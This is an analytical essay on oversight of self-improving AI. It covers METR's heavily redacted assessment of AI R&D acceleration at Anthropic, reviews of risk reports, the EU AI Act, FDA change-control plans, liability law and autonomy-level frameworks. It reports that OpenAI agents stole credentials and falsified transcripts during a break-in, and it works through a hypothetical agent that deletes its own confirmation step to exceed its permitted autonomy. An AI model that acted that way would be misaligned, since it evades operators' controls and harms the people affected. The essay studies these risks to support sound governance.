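METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers are confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

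Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% or the analysis of bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

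Despite the redactions, the public can at least partly examine the speed of progress through AECI and the alternative analyses. But it has to rely on METR's judgement about whether AI is responsible for that progress, which is the question that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling would imply for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

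The calculation treats a model's capability as the product of two things, training compute C and the efficiency A of the methods that use it. Growth rates of a product add up:

growth of capability = g_A + g_C

If this total doubles while compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all the extra growth. Their contribution, g_A, must rise to 2g_A + g_C, which is 2 + g_C/g_A times its old value. If compute had been contributing 50% to 100% as much as better methods, the researchers must now be improving their methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra gives that range, and widens it to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

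Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a standard economic model, if labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments grows no faster, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is around 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

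Guesses vary widely about how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. METR's note from July gives about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives about 5 times, and criticises Anthropic's estimate of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain its staff reported. These figures don't all define productivity in the same way, but the choice among them largely determines what a staff survey implies about overall progress. If researchers really are four times as productive, Anthropic would be close to doubling its rate of progress by Redwood's estimate, but far from it by its own.

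### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that two Claude models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In later reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument for it.

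In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR judged that the survey offered little evidence because it had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

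METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR wrote a second review to cover them.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.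 Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that rests on limited capability will not stay valid for long if capability is growing twice as fast as before. An airline whose agent is too weak to do much damage has the same problem, because each improvement to the agent reduces the safety margin.

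METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November together with the acceleration estimate. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

That review is the best example of what an assessor with inside access can add. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator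 implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how much doubt it left out.

### Assessors chosen by the assessed

Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and could withdraw the invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

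The third point is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors if it dislikes their findings, because their powers come from the state. METR can publish criticism, and Bovens's definition of accountability allows for bad publicity as a consequence and for informal obligations. But Anthropic accepted this obligation voluntarily, and nothing requires it to fix the problems METR finds.

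The evidence on assessors' independence is mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments. It does accept free use of companies' models, worth an estimated $400,000 in its investigation at OpenAI. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many people with such ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and specifies that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. This excludes the most obvious financial interest, but evaluators may still have friends at the company or want to be invited back.

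METR's published findings are the best evidence against Gyges's doubt about its willingness to criticise Anthropic. An assessor that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's risk report far from adequate, or announced that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. The people involved weren't looking for a dramatic result either. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Gyges wrote before METR published these reports, and although they show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, they don't give it any power over the company.

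Outside assessors are scarce, and the same people appear in several assessments. Cotra helped investigate OpenAI's agents and wrote the best-known public commentary on the Anthropic estimate. Greenblatt investigated the same OpenAI agents under contract to METR, produced one of the leading outside estimates of staff productivity, and helped with Cotra's calculation. They are good at this work, but if a few people who talk to each other do much of it, they may share the same mistaken assumptions. Similarly, an admission gate can let bad changes through if both of its tests miss them. Demand on METR's staff is also growing, as it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early discussions with others.

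More staff wouldn't fix the lack of agreed standards for assessing AI risk, which Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, regards as a more basic problem. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a capable AI system would try to escape human control. A model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to do well on the benchmark. Companies also don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public so that a wider group of researchers can develop such standards, and worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing".

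### Commercial interest and trade secrets

A company may have commercial reasons to exaggerate self-improvement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's estimate appeared, and investors might pay more for a company whose product helps build its successor. Outside measurement provides some protection against exaggeration, but the estimate relied on Anthropic's data and Anthropic's version of the benchmark index.

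The documents suggest, if anything, a motive to understate the speed-up. In August, the public report put it below 2, while the private one included the possibility that it was above 2. Anthropic's conversion from staff productivity to overall progress, which Redwood disputes, also makes acceleration look far away. One possible reason is that a twofold acceleration is one of the risk thresholds in Anthropic's own policy, so a company close to it has something to lose by reporting a higher number. An honest estimate could also have fallen just under 2. Outsiders can't tell from the public report which explanation is right, and a forum that checked only for exaggeration would miss any understatement.

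Redaction has a reasonable defence too. If Anthropic published exactly how AI speeds up its research, competitors could copy the methods and accelerate the race that worries METR. Anthropic also argues that some safety information could help malicious people. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their reasoned conclusions. The public then knows less than it would with full disclosure, but more than if the assessors had no access.

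Holding companies' secrets makes assessors a target for thieves. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A company can reasonably ask how well an assessor guards secrets before sharing them, but it can also use that question as an excuse not to share them.

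### What an assessment can establish on a company's terms

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026, and its November reports describe the transparency terms. The company being assessed may redact any non-public information. In return, METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed.

Readers can use an assessor's statements about redactions to judge how much trust its conclusions require. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. In November, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. The later conclusions therefore require much more trust, and readers can tell this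 without knowing what Anthropic removed.

The November work also shows that assessors need access to unpublished information. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private claims because it had both versions of the risk report, and it could see the full acceleration because it had scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented"; it included data on each stage of training, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. But as Lorica points out, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models, so it relied more on analysing the company's figures for those models than on producing its own.

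When a company controls the evidence, an outside assessor can find problems more reliably than it can rule them out. The company's control is no reason to doubt a finding of weak monitoring, because the company has an incentive to make its monitoring look good. A favourable finding is weaker evidence, because the assessor may not have seen the relevant records. OpenAI, for example, excluded its managers' decisions from the scope of METR's assessment, so METR could not establish anything about them, good or bad.

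An assessor could test for gaps with a random sample, as METR did with the agents' messages at OpenAI. At the airline, an auditor could choose 50 cancellations from customers' complaints and check whether each appears in the agent's log. This works because the complaints come from outside the airline. An equivalent is much harder to find for a company's research, where almost every record belongs to the company.

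The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. That reason is fair, but it leaves open what happens when the company and the assessor disagree. For example, Anthropic published a sentence about a factor of 2 in August, and METR could only explain in November why another wording would have been better.

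Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let Congress see the redacted evidence without the company's consent. Congress would know roughly what to ask for, because METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss.

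## What laws and official guidance require

A legislature can require companies to do what an outside assessor can only request. Several laws already oblige companies to keep records, supervise their AI systems, get changes approved, report incidents or pay for harm. Most treat an AI system as a product that changes little after approval, so their effect on an agent that rewrites itself is often uncertain.

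### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of these laws. It distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the airline example, the supplier of the agent is the provider and the airline is the deployer. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment, so changing itself doesn't take an agent outside the Act.

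Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems meant for any of eight listed areas, including education, employment and credit. Airline bookings are not on the list, so the airline example can only illustrate how the high-risk rules would work. An agent built for general use is harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which such a system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough.

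The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

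| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for systems in the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk rules for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply stay exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". A supplier could therefore sell a self-editing recruitment agent in 2027 and argue years later that no single edit was significant. The provision contains no test for when many small edits add up to one significant change.

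### Records and supervision

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The record must help people identify situations that could make the system dangerous or lead to a "substantial modification", a change that requires a new assessment. An agent's edits to itself seem to belong in this record. But for most systems, the article does not require the log to be hard to alter or to name whoever approved a change. The provider must also keep a description of relevant changes it has made to the system, but it is unclear whether that includes changes the agent made.

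Providers and deployers have to keep these logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough in the case of the boy's cancelled seat, where the harm came three weeks after the edit. But if an edit made in January caused no harm until September, the company might already have lawfully deleted the entry.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a problem few other laws mention by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An airline that gave its shift supervisor only a stop button and dozens of notices a week would struggle to show that it had met this standard.

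Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the two articles. A provider can build oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but the deployer has no clear duty, in their reading, to do so. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a risk, and follow the provider's instructions, though Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty to follow instructions extends to setting up complex oversight. A court could read that duty more strictly if the instructions explicitly required a person to approve every change.

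Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The service agent that learned to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings was in a similar loop, although its problem was a bad habit rather than bias in the usual sense.

### Stop buttons and rollback

Article 14 calls for overseers to be able to halt a system "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this works poorly for agents. A trigger-based emergency switch works only if someone can specify the triggers in advance, which is often impossible when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. Rollback requires a safe state to return to, but an agent may already have done something irreversible. People may also be unable to follow an agent's work quickly enough to know when to intervene.

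The objection to rollback is strongest for actions, because restoring a saved file cannot recover, for example, a seat that another passenger has taken. It is weaker for self-modifications, because an operator can undo an edit to the harness by restoring the previous version, as Akhtyamov points out. Wang and Qi's test of saved instructions supports this, while Tallam's experiments suggest that an agent's memory may preserve some of the unwanted behaviour. A regulator could reasonably require operators to save a copy of every version, as long as nobody treated this as a remedy for customers already harmed.

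A person can press the stop button without having predicted the particular emergency. OpenAI eventually stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It could have done so weeks earlier, but the people who saw the first signs did not understand them or lacked the authority to act. Singh therefore wants a safety team with the power to refuse a restart, and a written record of the reasons for each restart. He draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which each decision to accept a technical problem made the next problem easier to accept. Article 14 covers the ability to stop a system, but the decision to restart it needs at least as much attention.

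Some harms happen too fast for any person to stop. In *Governing AI that actually listens*, Mavračić (2026) proposes checking an agent's decisions against executable rules as it makes them. For example, a device about to give a risky dose of insulin at 2 a.m. would withhold it and alert a clinician. Mavračić is the founding director of the company Symbiotic Dynamics and offers no test results. The proposal puts the rules inside the agent, which would be a mistake if the agent can modify itself, because it could edit them. Software outside the agent could enforce the same rules instead.

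### Changes fixed in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The most important rule for self-improving agents is that a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

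Continuous learning would be impractical if every lesson an agent learned could trigger a new assessment, so Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, the Act's own explanation, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" (European Commission, *Recital 128*). That seems broad enough to include an agent that edits its own instructions, even though its model stays the same.

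The exception covers only planned changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), adds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It recommends guidance listing the kinds of change that can alter a system's risk, such as retraining the model, adding tools, revising the system prompt, changing safety filters and reorganising human oversight. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strictly regulators interpret the rule.

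A provider decides how broadly to describe its planned changes. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because a broad description at the start avoids new assessments later. In seven of the eight listed areas, including employment and credit, the provider also checks the description itself, because the conformity assessment involves no outside body. A provider could therefore write a vague plan, approve it, and treat almost any later edit as pre-determined. An authority could challenge this afterwards, but the edits would already be in use.

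CERRE also shows how a planned change to one system can cause problems in another. In its example, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. The provider recalibrates it on newer data, under a change plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Another system on the ward uses those risk scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The ward system hasn't changed, but its inputs now mean something different, so it may perform worse. Patients may therefore be less safe even if every provider complied with the rule on substantial modification.

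Agents raise the same problem and add to it by choosing their own tasks. If a company gives its staff a general-purpose assistant that can plan and use tools, the assistant may start doing something on the high-risk list, such as ranking job applicants, although nobody deployed it for that. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CERRE doubts that this rule works when the new purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

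The Digital Omnibus makes it somewhat easier for a company in that position to comply. The original provider must give the new provider documentation, information about known weaknesses, and technical access for testing. However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

### The American model for medical devices

The United States has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Medical device makers normally need a new authorisation for a significant change to a device. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the maker can carry out the planned changes without seeking another authorisation. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, calls for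 three documents.

The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans and says whether software will make them automatically or a person will be involved. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the system, test each new version and release it, including the score a version needs to pass. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effects they could have, which admission gates can miss.

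The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so there is an approved starting version to return to if they go wrong.

The main difference from the European rule is that a regulator reads the plan before the changes begin. The FDA also expects a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. This suits a device that retrains every few months to recognise the same disease in new scans, but it works much less well for an agent that can write any sentence into its instructions, because nobody can list all the possible sentences. The maker of such an agent would have to define the permitted kinds of change and block all others.

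### The airline's edit as a planned change

Neither regime necessarily applies to the airline, but it could use the same method. Suppose it writes a plan before turning on self-editing. Under the plan, the agent may change the wording of its messages and add steps where it asks the customer for information or confirmation. It may not remove such a step or change when it cancels, refunds or rebooks. Each permitted edit must pass a replay of 200 past conversations, including some with passengers who share a name, and the airline keeps every earlier version.

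| Edit the agent proposes | Within the plan? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Apologise before asking for the booking number" | Yes | Goes live if it passes the replay |
| "Confirm before any cancellation" | Yes | Goes live if it passes the replay |
| "Cancel duplicate bookings at once" | No | Waits for a person |
| Delete "confirm before any cancellation" | No | Waits for a person |

Wang and Qi's rule would have treated the second and third edits the same way, but a change plan separates them by what they allow the agent to do. The plan also catches the last edit, which would remove a safeguard.

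The plan protects the boy only if the airline draws the boundary well. If the plan had allowed "improvements to the handling of duplicate bookings", the harmful line would have been within it. Somebody also has to decide whether each edit is within the boundary. If an AI judge does this, the airline needs to know how often the judge mistakes a forbidden edit for a permitted one. The person who reviews the remaining edits may still approve a bad one, as the studies of human supervisors suggest, but has far fewer to read.

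A plan also helps with accountability because it identifies a human decision. A regulator could ask who wrote the boundary, what risks they considered and why they thought the replay was sufficient. If the agent went outside the plan, the regulator could ask why the software allowed this.

### Guidance for banks and for agents

American banks have long followed official guidance on managing the risk of the models they use in decisions such as lending. The three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and according to Akhtyamov, the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks must still obey the laws on lending and safe management, but the guidance gives them no standard for approving an agent's changes to itself. The EU lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so from December 2027 a lender there will need to consider whether its agent's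 changes to itself were pre-determined. Akhtyamov's credit-screening gate is meant to produce a record that a supervisor could review, but no supervisor has reviewed how it corresponds to the legal requirements.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. Under its four parts, an organisation should assess the risks and limit what its agents can do before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and warns about automation bias.

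Under a framework like Singapore's, the airline would probably require approval before the agent issues large refunds or deletes records. An edit to the agent's instructions can remove the confirmation step from thousands of later cancellations, but the airline might not think to require approval for it, because the edit itself harms nobody and is easy to reverse. An operator that follows the framework should therefore classify an edit by the most serious action it could affect.

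In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative promotes industry standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on their security and identity. It creates no legal duties, but the work on identity could help investigators, because a log is of little use if nobody can tell which agent took an action. A self-modifying agent's identity would need to include a version, so that investigators could tell which instructions the agent was following when it cancelled the boy's seat.

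The EU has so far done little to distinguish agents from other AI. The Digital Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies in a list of codes for organisations that want to become official assessors. An assessor can now state that it is competent to assess agents, but the code adds no requirements for the agents themselves.

### Reporting incidents

Once the high-risk rules apply, providers in the EU will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner if someone has died. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A cancelled seat would not normally qualify, nor would an agent that had worked for a month under an instruction nobody approved without causing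 any of these harms.

For some systems, the Digital Omnibus changes who receives the report. A company that developed both the model and the system built on it will in most cases report to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The AI Office can order such companies to give access to their systems, explain them and keep documents. Its inspectors can enter business premises and ask staff for explanations. A company that refuses to cooperate may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers cover every stage of accountability in Bovens's sense and, unlike METR's visits, don't depend on the company's consent. But the AI Office can use them only to enforce duties in the Act, and for high-risk systems most of those duties begin in December 2027 or later.

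Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must already assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues report that 24 developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control. It also lists adaptive learning and the ability to evade oversight as possible sources of risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it about how to control an agent.

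Much self-improvement happens before a model reaches the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models and systems before their release, except for testing in real-world conditions. CERRE considers it unresolved when internal use of a model becomes "placing on the market". It is uncertain how far the Act would apply to a company that used an unreleased model to design that model's successor. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also unreleased.

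California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the law, like New York's RAISE Act, attaches duties to the developer instead of to a particular model or system. This approach suits a model that keeps changing, but it leaves out capable agents from smaller companies.

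SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can count if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents stole credentials, and some falsified their transcripts, but they injured nobody. Whether the law required a report is debatable. The agents' messages on the German wiki would be even harder to fit into the definition.

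The FRONTIER Act would go further. Singh reports that it would require independent verification and that OpenAI supported this provision. In mid-September 2026, the act was still a bill in the House of Representatives. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Support from a company that the bill would regulate makes mandatory assessment seem more achievable, but until the bill becomes law, assessors such as METR still depend on invitations.

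### Paying for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent, and it expressly counts software as a product. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

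The new directive largely resolves the problem Matthias raised with his lift manufacturer. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software that is still within the manufacturer's control. If a device learned to give the wrong dose of insulin and injured a patient, its manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that the device was safe when it left the factory. Matthias could correctly reply that this settles who pays without showing that anyone was to blame.

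The directive also gives companies a reason to keep an audit trail. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. A court can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove.

The boy's family would get nothing from the directive, because it covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, and a lost seat is a purely financial loss. They would do better with ordinary contract law or the EU's rules on passengers' rights, under which an airline may owe fixed compensation if it refuses to board someone with a confirmed booking. These laws apply whether a clerk or an agent made the mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend using existing law, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation,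 because it already regulates the environments in which agents operate.

A company may not be able to avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for wrong advice about fares from its website's chatbot, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

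AB 316 does not make the defendant automatically liable. The family would still have to prove its case, and the airline could still argue that it could not have foreseen the cancellation or that someone else was at fault. But the law covers developers, those who modify a system and users, so no company in the chain can defend itself just by saying that the agent rewrote itself. The dispute would instead be about what each company did.

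Public authorities can seek remedies beyond compensation, as California has done in its suit against OpenAI. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives private individuals no right to sue for breaches of the Act itself, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the AI Office and national authorities.

### Duties and their effect

These texts establish what companies must do and what an authority may demand from them, but they can't show whether companies comply. There is no record yet of compliance with the EU's high-risk rules, because the first of them will not apply for another year. Even perfect compliance might not prevent much harm. A provider could build a stop button and a deployer could assign a trained person to use it, but that person might still approve most of the dangerous actions, as professional testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

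Much will depend on whether the authorities have enough qualified staff. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had recommended 100 for the unit that enforces the rules on these models. Gardhouse and colleagues report that base salaries for senior technical staff range from $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. The AI Office also has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power it would need to test the largest models.

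In November 2026, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for giving it incorrect or misleading information, but it still needs people who can tell when an answer about a self-improving system is incomplete.

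## Proposed frameworks and how they have been tested

Most laws let companies decide how much an agent may do without approval. Several groups have proposed ways to make that decision, some for agents that serve customers and others for AI systems that help build their successors. There is much less evidence about these frameworks than about the gates and human supervisors they rely on.

### Permission and ability

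Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, wanted a scheme that lawyers and risk managers could use as easily as engineers. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, they rate each agent application twice. Its Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, describes what it can technically do. Its Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, describes what the company lets it do. This second level should never exceed the accountability the company is prepared to accept.

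| Level | What people do | What the agent may do | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Call the agent for each task | One limited task at a time | An error the caller can correct directly |
| A2 | Ask for advice, then decide and act | Recommend, without acting | Advice that makes a human decision worse |
| A3 | Supervise | Multi-step work in which people can approve, reverse or limit the effects of each action | An unwanted action |
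| A4 | Set goals and constraints | Open-ended work, including irreversible actions, without approval of each step | A mistake in the design |
| A5 | Set policies | Make and carry out its own decisions within those policies | A failure of governance |

The capability rating sets an upper limit, so an agent at C3 cannot go above A3. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering how much damage the agent could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3.

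The airline's agent can plan and complete a whole rebooking, so it might rate C4. At A3, a person would have to approve each cancellation, because the airline can't reliably undo it. Alternatively, the airline could make cancellations reversible by holding every cancelled seat for a day before reselling it, and the boy could then have had his seat back.

Unlike a rating based on ability, a rating based on accountability doesn't go out of date each time a better model appears. It also makes someone accept responsibility before anything goes wrong, so a regulator knows whom to ask. But a company may readily accept accountability when the consequences of failure are minor. If the airline owes only a refund and an apology for a wrongly cancelled seat, it might choose A4 without qualms. The passengers have no say in that choice unless a court or regulator can impose more serious consequences.

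An agent that can modify itself can also, in effect, raise its own level. Suppose the airline's agent is at A3 only because its instructions include "confirm before any cancellation". If the agent deletes that line, it is doing A4 work with A3 permission, though no reviewer has changed its rating. Zheng and colleagues want reviewers to examine the harness as well as the model, which implies a new review whenever the harness changes. It would be safer to prevent the agent from changing whatever keeps it at its level. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends this for the approval of changes, the top-level permissions and the authority to restore an earlier version. It also recommends testing, after any change to logging, whether the log still captures the evidence. These recommendations are based on known cases of tampering and still need testing in use.

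ExxonMobil has used the scheme on a deployed data engineering agent, which reviewers deliberately kept at a lower level than its abilities allowed. This shows that a company can apply the scheme, but one application isn't enough to show that the scheme prevents harm or that different reviewers would give the same rating.

### Earned autonomy

Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety also backed the principle that operators should give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. This is difficult to apply to self-improving agents because a good record may belong to an earlier version of the agent.

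If an agent makes a serious mistake with probability p on each booking, the chance that it makes none in n bookings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 50,000 bookings without a serious mistake, the airline can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 17,000, as long as the bookings are independent and the agent stays the same.

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 bookings a day and edits itself once a day. Each version then handles only 2,000 bookings, too few to rule out a serious mistake in about one in every 670 bookings. To regain the old level of confidence, a version would have to run for 25 days without an edit.

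One response is to collect the proposed edits and release them together once a month. Each version would then run long enough to build a track record, but customers would have to put up with known faults for longer. Another is to replay old cases with the new version. Where it acts exactly as the old version did, the old record plausibly still counts, so the airline needs new evidence only where the two differ. Replaying works best for small edits, and it can't test situations that never came up in the old cases.

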